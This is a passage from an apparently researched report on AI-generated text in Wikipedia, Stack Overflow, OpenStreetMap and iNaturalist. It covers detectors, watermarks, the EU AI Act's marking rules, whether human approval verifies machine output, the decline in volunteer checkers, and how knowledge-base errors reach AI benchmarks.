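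A second detector helps less if it is similar to the first, because the two tend to miss the same texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-written test texts that the open Pangram model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. By contrast, the open model and Binoculars wrongly flagged the same human-written texts about as often as chance would predict.

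The same paper describes what can happen when people treat a detector's score as proof. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story. The prize began reviewing the story. The author denied using AI, and no finding had followed when the paper appeared. A low error rate across thousands of old texts can't show whether the detector was wrong about this story. Wiki Education avoids such disputes by using a flag only as a reason to check the sources.

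### Watermarks

AI companies could remove much of this guesswork by marking text as their models produce it. In one common watermark design, a secret key and the preceding word determine how the vocabulary is split at each step into two halves, usually called green and red. The program then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words to check for the watermark.

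About half the words in ordinary text should be green. A 200-word paragraph should therefore have about 100 green words, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 15 either way. If a watermarked paragraph has 140, fewer than one in ten million unmarked paragraphs of the same length would have as many. Unlike a judgement about style, this test has a false-match rate that anyone can calculate in advance and that doesn't depend on how the writer learned English.

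The watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives when someone pastes the whole paragraph. Copying only part of the paragraph weakens the evidence. A 20-word sentence with 14 green words (those the watermark favors) has the same proportion of green words as the full paragraph, but about 6% of unmarked sentences of that length would have at least as many.

Editing also weakens the watermark. If copyeditors change enough words to break half the pattern, the 200-word paragraph will have about 120 green words. An unmarked paragraph reaches that count roughly three times in a thousand. That error rate might be acceptable for checking one suspicious paragraph, but checking one paragraph from each of seven million articles would produce about 20,000 false matches. Translation replaces every word and normally removes this kind of watermark completely.

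Hans and colleagues note that only somebody with full control over a model can watermark its output. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Wikipedia would also need the secret key or a checking service from every company whose text it wanted to recognise. A missing watermark would therefore never show that a person wrote the text.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is information attached to a file, such as which program made it and when. The maker includes a hash of the content and signs both, much as an organisation could sign a snapshot of its database. Anyone can then confirm who signed the metadata and that the content hasn't changed since. C2PA is an industry standard for doing this with photographs, video and other files.

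A signed statement of origin works well for an image that somebody uploads whole but poorly for a paragraph, because people who copy text normally leave the statement behind. Even if they copied the statement too, moving one comma would change the hash, and the signature would no longer match. Someone can also deliberately remove the statement without leaving a trace in the text.

A knowledge base could avoid this problem by checking the signature when the text arrives and recording the result in its own history. The history would then still show the origin of the bridge sentence from the invented example after a copyeditor had reworded it. English Wikipedia's LLM Paste Check already looks for information that chatbots attach to copied text, though it uses that information to warn the editor.

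### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The method must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. EU negotiators had agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December, so it now covers both.

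The Act doesn't prescribe one technique. A draft code of practice that the European Commission published in December 2025 called for providers to combine several, including metadata and watermarks, because no single method was enough. Copying text removes its metadata but not a watermark in its wording, though heavy editing can still defeat both.

The law also doesn't require providers to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. This could exempt the basic copyediting that English Wikipedia allows, which is among the hardest AI uses to detect afterwards.

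A separate rule requires organisations and professionals to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility, and it doesn't apply to people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A volunteer who pastes a marked paragraph into Wikipedia therefore has no duty under the Act to mention the chatbot or keep the mark.

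## Does human approval make a machine-made record verified?

Under the EU's exemption for reviewed text, a person's approval makes up for a machine's authorship. Many knowledge bases rest on a similar assumption. OpenStreetMap accepts a machine-traced building once a mapper has looked at it in Rapid, and Wikipedia's criterion for speedy deletion covers only machine-generated pages that nobody has reviewed. However, people can approve a record without checking it, and the database usually stores only the approval.

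### What a click can mean

Suppose a program suggests "Territory of Canada" as a description of Yukon, and an editor taps a button to publish it. The editor may have glanced at the words and seen nothing odd, found the same fact in the article, or already known it from living in Yukon. The record looks the same in all three cases, as with OpenStreetMap's source tag.

Human approval verifies a machine-made record only if the reviewer compares it with a source or knows the fact independently. A reviewer who just glances at the record will catch nonsense and bad spelling but miss plausible mistakes. One who compares it with a source will catch claims that the source doesn't support, but not mistakes in the source itself. Someone who knows the fact independently can catch those mistakes too, but may misremember, and gives readers nothing to check.

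### How often programmers missed ChatGPT's mistakes

Even people who try to check a machine's answer often miss its mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then tested whether 12 programmers, 11 of them students, could spot the errors.

Each participant was given eight questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and a person's answer in the same format. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and completed about five questions on average.

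The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though all of them had tested code from at least one answer. They were better at telling which answer came from ChatGPT, succeeding 81% of the time. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had convinced them. Errors were easiest to miss when finding them meant running code or reading long documentation.

The sample was small, and four minutes per question is not long. But the researchers asked participants to judge correctness and gave them a second answer to compare. Someone accepting a suggestion in an editing program usually has neither advantage.

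The free version of ChatGPT at the time used GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer programming mistakes, so the 52% figure is out of date. The miss rate may now be higher if the remaining mistakes are subtler, or lower if programmers have learned what to look for.

If reviewers still missed 39% of wrong answers and accepted every correct one, about 30% of the approved answers from the 2023 model would be wrong. With a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, about 2% of the approved answers would be wrong. The second set would be much more reliable even though the reviewers were no more careful, mostly because the model was better.

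### Short descriptions in Wikipedia's Android app

Wikipedia shows a short description under an article's title in search results. A pilot in its Android app tested whether editors could use Descartes, a language model trained to write these descriptions. Editors could accept a suggestion, change it, or write their own. Šakota, Brant and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*, report that 375 editors saw suggestions for 3,968 articles over a month and a half, and 256 of those editors published 2,125 machine-written descriptions.

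Volunteers then graded a sample from 1 to 5. The accepted suggestions averaged 4.1, and 90% of them scored at least 3. Descriptions that people wrote averaged 4.2. The graders would have reverted 2.3% of the accepted suggestions, but 15% of the descriptions by editors who saw no suggestion. By these measures, the accepted suggestions were about as good as descriptions that people wrote.

The pilot can't show how much of that quality came from the editors' approval. The graders did not score the suggestions that editors rejected, so nobody knows whether the editors picked out the good ones. In the detailed logs, editors published 62% of the accepted suggestions unchanged. Those averaged 4.2, and the ones that editors modified averaged 4.1. The modifications may still have helped, since editors may have changed the suggestions that most needed it.

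An editor's experience seems to matter. Suggestions accepted by editors with fewer than 50 edits averaged 3.6, and those accepted by more experienced editors averaged 4.4. Šakota and colleagues conclude that experienced editors choose better, but the two groups were describing slightly different sets of articles, because only editors with at least 50 edits saw suggestions for biographies of living people. The researchers recommended that six language editions, including English, offer the feature only to editors with at least 50 edits.

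Only 0.5% of editors used the function for reporting bad suggestions, and Wikipedia users reverted only 20 of the 2,125 machine-written descriptions during the pilot. If the graded sample was typical, the graders would have reverted about 49. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that people have checked the records and found them sound.

Incorrect dates were a common complaint. The researchers recommended showing a description with a date only if the article's text supports that date. A program would make this check, which a hurried editor might skip.

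### Faster mapping and the work it leaves for validators

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) organises volunteers to map places where aid agencies work. In 2021 it compared mapping in Rapid with mapping in iD, a web editor without AI suggestions. According to HOT's summary (bo_hot, 2021), beginners worked much faster with the suggestions but no more accurately. Advanced mappers slowed down at first and then became more efficient, also without a change in quality. The summary gives no figures for these effects.

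In HOT's projects, other volunteers called validators review the mapped buildings. When beginners map faster, validators have more beginner-quality data to review, which HOT calls a "validation bottleneck". HeiGIT, drawing on HOT's experiments, says much of the improvement in machine-made data happens during human validation, when mappers refine shapes and add detail. The person who first accepts a building may therefore contribute less to its quality than the person who reviews it later.

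*User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) describes a later test that shows how much work can remain for validators. HOT asked a group at Masaryk University in Czechia to test the first version of fAIr, its AI-assisted mapping tool. In November 2024, 26 people each spent 45 minutes mapping buildings with fAIr and 45 minutes drawing them by hand in JOSM, with half starting on each tool. Validators then judged every building.

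| Mappers | Tool | Buildings per minute | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 beginners | JOSM, by hand | 2.89 | 79.3% |
| 14 beginners | fAIr | 2.08 | 80.4% |
| 12 experienced | JOSM, by hand | 5.69 | 93.5% |
| 12 experienced | fAIr | 1.84 | 75.4% |

The experienced mappers' error rate nearly quadrupled when they used fAIr, from 6.5% to 24.6%. They knew how to map buildings correctly, but the model's outlines they approved fell short of their usual standard. The tools explain some of the difference, since fAIr often merged separate buildings and did not let people map complex shapes properly, while JOSM has special tools for drawing buildings.

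Other tests of AI-assisted mapping have gone better. A case study published by ALNAP, a network for learning from humanitarian work, reports that fAIr nearly doubled mapping speed. *Centaur VGI* describes a different system that improved speed and quality for most users. The tool's design evidently matters a great deal, so a label that records only "AI-assisted, human-approved" would cover work of very different quality.

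AI suggestions can also influence what people choose to map. In a comment on HOT's summary, the mapper G1asshouse described starting to feel forced to map what the AI had found, but was more frustrated by how hard it was to report false detections. If a mapper can't easily record that a suggested building doesn't exist, the next mapper may see the same suggestion and accept it.

HeiGIT recruited 37 student mappers in Ghana to correct machine-traced roads in areas they knew, so it could see what people do with suggestions. It gave some areas to several people without telling them that others had the same area. The model probably made a mistake wherever most of them make the same correction. If each changes something different, one person's approval is weak evidence that the road is right. HeiGIT has described the study's design but not the results.

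### Paid translators and the four-warning rule

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), whose translators introduced the citation errors described earlier, requires a person to review every sentence before publication. It had published 10,000 articles by April 2026. Besides the swapped sources, Lebleu found that a translation about the 1879 French Senate election contained paragraphs based on unrelated material. Editors also complained that many translators had poor English and did not read through their work.

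*Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports OKA's own study of 119 articles in ten language pairs, from AI draft to publication. Translators changed 27% of the machine's text. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

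These figures show that the translators were doing real work, and Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish the drafts unreviewed. But the study counted only the errors that translators corrected, and a reader of the finished article needs to know how many they missed.

Zimmermann also writes that editors had flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for serious problems. This is a count of complaints, like the reports in the Descartes pilot. Lebleu found several errors by checking only the first few translations on a list, which suggests that many more had gone unnoticed.

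Time may be part of the explanation. The study recorded 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. In a job advertisement quoted by 404 Media, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. That allows at most two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann says OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas, and that some of the bad translations came from people who had worked unusually fast. OKA's *Instructions for editors* says its translators are usually new to editing Wikipedia.

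English Wikipedia's editors chose not to ban OKA's translations, but they set a rule for blocking its translators. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if anyone finds another example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without examining each piece, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Under this rule, how much a translator's approval counts depends on whether the work they approved earlier passed verification.

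OKA also tightened its instructions. Translators may now translate a sentence only if they have opened the inline sources for its claims and found that they clearly support those claims. OKA is also testing a second language model that compares each translation with the original. This could catch a sentence the translator added, but it would miss an error already in the French article.

Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline requires all editors who translate into English to know both languages and to check that the original article's sources support the text. But the page history doesn't record that check.

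### Research grade on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist, people upload photographs or sound recordings of wild plants and animals. A computer vision model suggests species from the photographs. Users can accept a suggestion or enter their own identification, and others can agree or propose a different one.

According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation becomes "research grade" when more than two-thirds of the people who identified it, and at least two, agree on a species. The uploader counts as one of the two. If one person disagrees, three others have to agree. The observation also needs a date, a location and a photograph or recording.

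On iNaturalist, anyone can identify observations, and experts get no extra weight (Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*). A 2017 post on the site, *Identification Quality Experiment Update*, called the threshold "pretty naive" and suggested taking people's past accuracy into account, but raised the concern that users would find such a system opaque. One participant in the forum thread *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* defends the label as clearly defined but accepts that it shows only that "someone else clicked the agree button".

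iNaturalist then uses these identifications to train its vision model. In 2017, a species entered the model once it had 20 research-grade observations, according to Mongabay's *Smartphone app combines computer vision and crowdsourcing to explore Earth's biodiversity* (2017). By January 2026, the threshold was about 60 observations and 100 photographs, and the model covered 112,613 species and other groups. iNaturalist retrains the model every month or two, according to its *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026).

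If the model confuses two similar beetles and users accept its suggestions, the mislabelled photographs can enter the next model's training data. Testing may not reveal the problem. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a forum discussion, explains that the tests used research-grade observations and compared the model's answers with the community's identifications, not an expert standard. A repeated mistake would therefore count as correct, as with wrong annotations in protein databases.

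So far, the loop does not seem to have ruined the data. In a 2024 experiment with 10,000 observations and more than 2,750 volunteer validators, iNaturalist found that 95% of research-grade observations were correct. Callaghan and colleagues cite a later experiment in which 1% were wrong and another 8% uncertain. These are averages, and the error rate could be much higher for records of a rare beetle that resembles a common one. The validators could also make mistakes, especially if they relied on the same suggestions.

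The forum post *Accuracy Experiment* reports that the share of wrong and uncertain identifications seemed to rise gradually over 15 years of observations. The vision model could have contributed to this. But people have also had less time to correct newer observations, which may include species that are harder to identify, so the trend alone is not evidence of a feedback loop.

### When two people count as one

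Agreement between two people is strong evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated. Their judgments aren't independent when both rely on the same suggestion or when the second person follows the first.

Suppose the vision model misidentifies 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, and a person shown a wrong suggestion accepts it half the time. After one person's review, 500 identifications would still be wrong, an error rate of 5%. If a second person had the same error rate, and their mistakes were unrelated to the first person's, both would be wrong about only 5% of those 500, or 25 photographs.

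But if both people see the model's suggestions, both can be misled by the same 1,000 wrong ones. If the first person accepts 500 of them and the second accepts half of those, 250 wrong identifications end up with two people's approval. If the second person simply trusts the first, all 500 do.

The last case can easily happen on iNaturalist. A beginner uploads a photograph without knowing the species, a more experienced user names it, and the beginner clicks "agree" out of politeness or trust. The observation may then become research grade based on one person's judgement. The identification is probably correct if that user is an expert, but no second person has made it independently.

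iNaturalist has some protection against this. Its method for combining identifications slightly favours dissent, because dissenters have often turned out to be right, according to iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*. The photograph also stays beside the identification, so an expert can examine the same evidence years later.

iNaturalist keeps the full identification history, so a researcher can see who named the species first and who agreed later. Each week it sends openly licensed research-grade observations to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, where many scientists get their data. Callaghan and colleagues note that these exports leave out the identification history. Someone using the exported file can't tell whether five specialists named a beetle or a beginner and a friend approved it.

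### What a record of a check would contain

An approval counts as verification only if there is a record of who checked the content, against what, and when. The record should also identify the exact version checked, because a later editor may change the content. Noting what the person saw beforehand would help others judge whether two approvals were independent. The table applies these criteria to the invented bridge sentence and a machine-traced building.

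| Information | Bridge sentence | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Account name | Account name |
| What they checked | The exact wording | The outline, including its corner points |
| Against what | A page and a quoted passage from the book | A dated photograph, or a visit |
| When | Date of the check | Date of the check |
| What they saw first | The chatbot's draft | The model's outline |

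Editing software could automatically fill in the account, date and version, and often the suggestion too. The volunteer would have to supply the evidence. For the bridge sentence, copying the passage takes under a minute once the volunteer has found it, and Wiki Education already asks its participants for such quotations. Getting the book and finding the page takes more effort, but an honest check requires that anyway.

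Recording that a mapper has checked a building could take longer than the check itself. The experienced mappers in the Masaryk test needed about 10.5 seconds to draw each building by hand. Spending another five seconds on a form for each building would cut their speed by about a third, from 5.7 buildings a minute to 3.9. A single answer for a whole upload would take almost no time, but it would cover buildings that the mapper barely looked at.

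Volunteers also need a way to record a check that finds nothing wrong. On iNaturalist, people do this by adding an agreeing identification, which leaves the photograph and the existing name unchanged. OpenStreetMap could offer a similar button for mappers who have gone past a building and seen that it is still there.

The form should let people answer "accepted without checking" and still keep their contribution. Otherwise they would have a reason to hide that they hadn't checked, just as contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI when AI text is banned.

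## Will enough people remain to do the verifying?

A record of a check preserves work already done, but people still have to check claims added later and notice when new software makes an old programming answer wrong. Volunteers do most of this work, and far fewer of them are now active on Stack Overflow.

### From 200,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Programmers asked about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. The monthly count had fallen to around 4,000 by December 2025 and to 969 by September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Users had asked 808 questions by 24 October, on pace for about 1,000 that month.

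Reports often give different figures for the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow in the same month. For December 2025, Tangermann's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* gives 3,607, while Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862. Most figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a searchable public copy of the site's database. It leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count shrinks as users and moderators delete posts. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) suggests that this is a reason the figures differ. It would explain why *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, while later counts give about 17,900.

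However, some counts have risen, which deletion can't explain.

| Month | Earlier reports | PPC Land, August 2026 | KIberblick, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,607 and 3,862 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | | 1,442 | 1,175 |

Either somebody restored hundreds of deleted questions from December 2025, or the Data Explorer's contents changed in some other way. All four counts for that month are about 98% below the peak, so the trend is the same whichever count is right.

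Fewer questions don't necessarily mean worse checking. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that easy questions on well-documented subjects disappeared first. Volunteers had probably answered many of those before. But KIberblick points out that a chatbot's answer stays in one person's chat history. Nobody else can vote on it or comment that it no longer works in a newer version, so new programming tools build up few publicly checked answers.

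### ChatGPT or the moderators?

The number of monthly questions on Stack Overflow began to decline around 2014 and had almost halved by the time ChatGPT came out, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. Many users blame the site's moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation.

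Two developers interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) disagree about how much AI was to blame. Behnam Bastani said that years of gatekeeping had driven programmers away before AI sped up the decline. Vincent Schmalbach replied that people had accepted the moderation and kept using the site, and that AI was what killed it. Both can be right, since people who already had reason to leave because of poor treatment later had chatbots as an alternative.

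*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measures ChatGPT's early effect by comparing the change on Stack Overflow with the change on four similar sites over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all five sites equally. Two of the four were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not officially access ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, and ChatGPT's free version was then poor at mathematics.

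Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Weekly questions and answers had taken about six years to fall from 110,000 to 60,000, then fell to 40,000 in half a year. Moderation problems that had built up over years can't easily explain such a sudden drop.

The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. But Stack Overflow banned chatbot answers only five days after ChatGPT's release, so the estimate may partly reflect the ban. It also covers only activity up to May 2023, and questions kept falling after that, from 788,512 in all of 2023 to 108,981 in 2025.

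Some volunteers also stopped checking posts in protest. In *Productivity gain, community strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) found that users closed fewer questions during the 2023 moderators' strike, while reports of bad posts piled up. After Stack Overflow agreed in 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some contributors deleted or scrambled their own answers. One complained of "curating Google's data set for free". Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that these conflicts caused the decline. But people who check answers for free to help other programmers may be less willing to do it for an AI company.

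Not every forum has lost much of its activity to chatbots. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined communities whose questions a model can answer directly, and its results rule out a decline in help-seeking of more than 3.4%.

### Who stopped answering

Losing experts would do more damage than losing beginners, because experts are better at spotting wrong answers. Findings differ on whether experts left faster than beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls in posts by newcomers and by people who had posted more than 100 times. A later study by Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

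Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared groups of Stack Overflow users in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. After the release, people who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mainly asked questions posted more answers on average, but these resembled GPT-3.5's more closely than before, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The study had no comparison site, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers or other events at the time.

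The average rose, but fewer of the regular askers answered questions. In the year before ChatGPT, 7,308 of them answered at least one, compared with only 3,413 in the year after. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because the researchers selected people who were active in the first year. Still, fewer experienced people were writing answers on the site just as more of the answers began to look machine-written.

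Stack Overflow rejects the idea that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president of community said that 64% of developers in its 2026 survey visited less often for simple questions, but that developers also reported coming to verify answers from AI. The archive is useful to these visitors, but someone who confirms a chatbot's code and leaves adds no new check to it. The company has also opened a test version of a site where AI agents share and verify solutions, so machines would do some of the new checking.

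### What bans did to participation

If volunteers are scarce, it matters whether a ban on machine-written answers attracts them or drives them away. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study in the journal Information Systems Research, compares Stack Overflow, which banned such answers, with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that the ban did not cover. The study found that after the ban, people on Stack Overflow wrote longer answers that received more upvotes, but they posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

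The fall in posts is hard to attribute to the ban, since ChatGPT had appeared the same week. Reddit users could use ChatGPT too, but if it was better at answering Stack Overflow's questions than Reddit's, it would have drawn more people away from Stack Overflow even without a ban. The researchers therefore checked their findings against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. They also ran an experiment with 440 people, which suggested that contributors try harder to show their knowledge when a site restricts AI text.

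Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied more sites and reached a different result in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They matched 18 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, with similar communities. The 18 had banned AI text by April 2023, and the others had not. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%, though the number of answers per question did not change.

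Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Ma, He and colleagues found that questions increased where chatbots are less reliable and people value contact with others. Answers slowed where chatbots do well, which suggests that some contributors had been using chatbots to save time. Contributors also wrote longer posts after a ban, which may have taken more time.

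The difference in topics explains part of the disagreement. A ban may attract questions to a parenting or travel community but not to a programming site. Topic doesn't explain why *Unraveling the Impact* found a fall in programming questions while Ma, He and colleagues found no significant change in technical communities. ChatGPT's release, which coincided with the ban, may account for that difference.

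The evidence that a ban improves answers is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it deters newcomers. Both studies of bans found longer answers, and Stack Overflow's answers also gained votes relative to Reddit's. The evidence for a fall in first-time contributors comes from a supplementary analysis of one site. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that newcomers and experts on that site reduced their posts by similar amounts, so newcomers did not react unusually strongly to that winter's events.

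### Wikipedia has lost readers but not many edits

Human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers, according to PPC Land. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since people often begin editing after they notice a mistake in an article. So far, the effect on editing seems small. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research as finding "muted effects on editing". But Kim and colleagues cite a study in which views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would write, so losses in some subjects may be larger than the average.

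Wikipedia may be less likely than Stack Overflow to lose volunteers because of chatbots, since its editors don't have to wait for a question. When programmers ask a chatbot instead, Stack Overflow's volunteers have fewer questions to answer, but a Wikipedia editor can still open an article and look for unsupported claims.

The kind of work volunteers do can also change while the total number of edits stays steady. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) examined English Wikipedia's project pages, where editors set policies, run noticeboards and organise clean-ups. After ChatGPT's release, edits to these pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to their discussion pages fell by 25%. The number of people editing them fell too. The study compares parts of one encyclopedia, so it can't show that ChatGPT was the cause. However, cleanup volunteers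 take disputed machine-written text to pages like these, which could be short of people even if the number of article edits held steady.

### Languages with few editors

A shortage of volunteers is most serious in small language editions, where there may be nobody to check a new article. In 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its main administrator, Kenneth Wehr, had requested the closure, Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review that September. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written most of the articles, many with machine translation, and almost no speakers were editing.

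Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers working in four African languages told Judah that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are estimates, but the volunteers who made them can read the text.

Editors from larger editions can't easily help. An English speaker could check the date in a Greenlandic article against its source but could not tell whether the sentence around it made sense. Detectors are also a poor substitute, since they tend to work much worse outside English.

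Mistakes in these editions can also spread through translation programs. In some languages, Wikipedia makes up much of the text available online, so developers train these programs on it. If a program learns an invented word from a bad article, it may use the word in its next translation, which another well-meaning outsider then publishes. Developers of English models can dilute such errors with large amounts of older human writing, but a small language may have little of it.

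### Does AI free volunteers to check?

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is more hopeful. Its 2025 AI strategy proposes that AI take over routine work and leave judgement to people. Song and colleagues say the strategy covers translation, moderation and patrolling (watching new edits for damage). If this works, fewer volunteers could do more checking.

Korean Wikipedia has tested part of this idea. According to one of its editors, it has about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors. In May 2025 it introduced WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and adapt their links, templates and citations. A Korean editor developed it with support from Wikimedia Korea, to which one of the study's authors belongs.

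In its first ten months, only 55 people used WikiVault, most of them very experienced. They created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1% of all new ones, and contributed 27% of the text added to the encyclopedia. Song and colleagues interviewed ten users, several of whom said the tool spared them tedious formatting. One finally translated an article that had seemed too much work for two decades.

The volunteers did not have enough time to check everything they could now translate. The tool produced about 25 articles a day. If checking one took an hour, the 20 or so people who used WikiVault in an average month would each have needed to spend about 75 minutes a day checking. Some users compared each translation closely with the original, while another usually published immediately and planned to review the text later.

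Even careful reviewers often checked only the translation. One user looked up references that were free online but said many others required library access that was hard to get from Korea. Using WikiVault therefore meant trusting that English editors had read their sources properly.

Other editors did not make up the shortfall either. In the week after creation, WikiVault articles were 1.9 percentage points less likely than similar new articles to be edited by a person. They were 13.6 points more likely to have text removed during the week they were created, but the translators may have done this themselves while tidying up.

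One editor counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. The community formed a team to work through the backlog and, on 23 February 2026, limited how often each person could use WikiVault each day. The tool automatically tags every edit made with it, so volunteers could see how fast its output was growing and set up a separate category for the articles that needed review. They could not have done this reliably with text pasted from an ordinary chatbot.

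The Korean results are evidence against the claim that faster writing leaves more time for checking, but AI tools could still speed up the checking itself, as CLAIRE did for experienced editors looking for contradictions between articles. Such tools help most where knowledgeable editors are already active. Korean Wikipedia had enough of them to form a review team and agree on a limit after the backlog appeared. An edition with only a handful of fluent editors would need a limit from the start, because even a few translations a day could be more than they can read.

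## What happens to the evaluation and oversight of later AI systems

Mistakes that volunteers have no time to find can end up in the tests used to measure AI systems. A test of factual knowledge compares a system's answer with a reference answer, which the scorer treats as correct. Many reference answers come from Wikipedia or Wikidata, so a mistake there can lead the scorer to mark a correct answer wrong. Researchers also use people's judgements to train and check the programs that grade AI systems, but some of the people they pay for these judgements now get them from a chatbot.

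### Where reference answers come from

Researchers were building tests from Wikipedia well before ChatGPT. For Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, annotators took queries that people had typed into Google's search engine and marked the answers in Wikipedia articles. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) produced the 185,445 claims in *FEVER* by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. They judged the claims against Wikipedia, so a claim that repeated an article's error would be labelled as supported.

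Short questions don't show how accurate a model is when it writes at length. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore asked models to write biographies of 183 people and split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Annotators looked for each fact in English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that they found there:

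score = supported facts ÷ all facts

ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model compares each fact with Wikipedia passages.

The score measures agreement with a chosen source, and Min and colleagues assumed that the source does not contradict itself. But when they examined 30 statements by a search-based system that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found one case where Wikipedia did contradict itself. A table correctly listed one award that the Indian film director Sajid Nadiadwala had won for *Kick*. According to the text, he had won several, but the news article cited there did not support this. The system had repeated the text, so an annotator who read only that sentence in Wikipedia would have marked the statement as supported.

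Recent tests use Wikidata because a program can turn its statements into questions. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two snapshots of Wikidata, finds statements that editors have added or changed, and generates questions that have exactly one answer in the database. *BlindToChange* (2026) uses 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026 to test whether AI agents notice that their knowledge is out of date. One language model writes its questions, and another grades the answers.

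### Fixed tests and live checkers

FEVER's answers date from 2018, so none of them can come from ChatGPT. A fixed test keeps its original errors but doesn't gain new ones.

The older errors are common enough to matter. Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE, their program for finding contradictions within Wikipedia, and found that at least 3.3% of the encyclopedia's facts contradict another fact in it. They also found such contradictions for 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a 2021 successor to FEVER, and for 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset in which each question should have a single answer.

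One claim in the FEVEROUS fact-checking test concerns the French title of Duke of Châtellerault. One Wikipedia article dates the title to 1515, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates it 23 years earlier. A system that finds the article will label the claim supported, and one that finds the table will label it refuted. A contradiction like this shows that one of the statements is wrong, but not that the test's answer is based on the wrong one.

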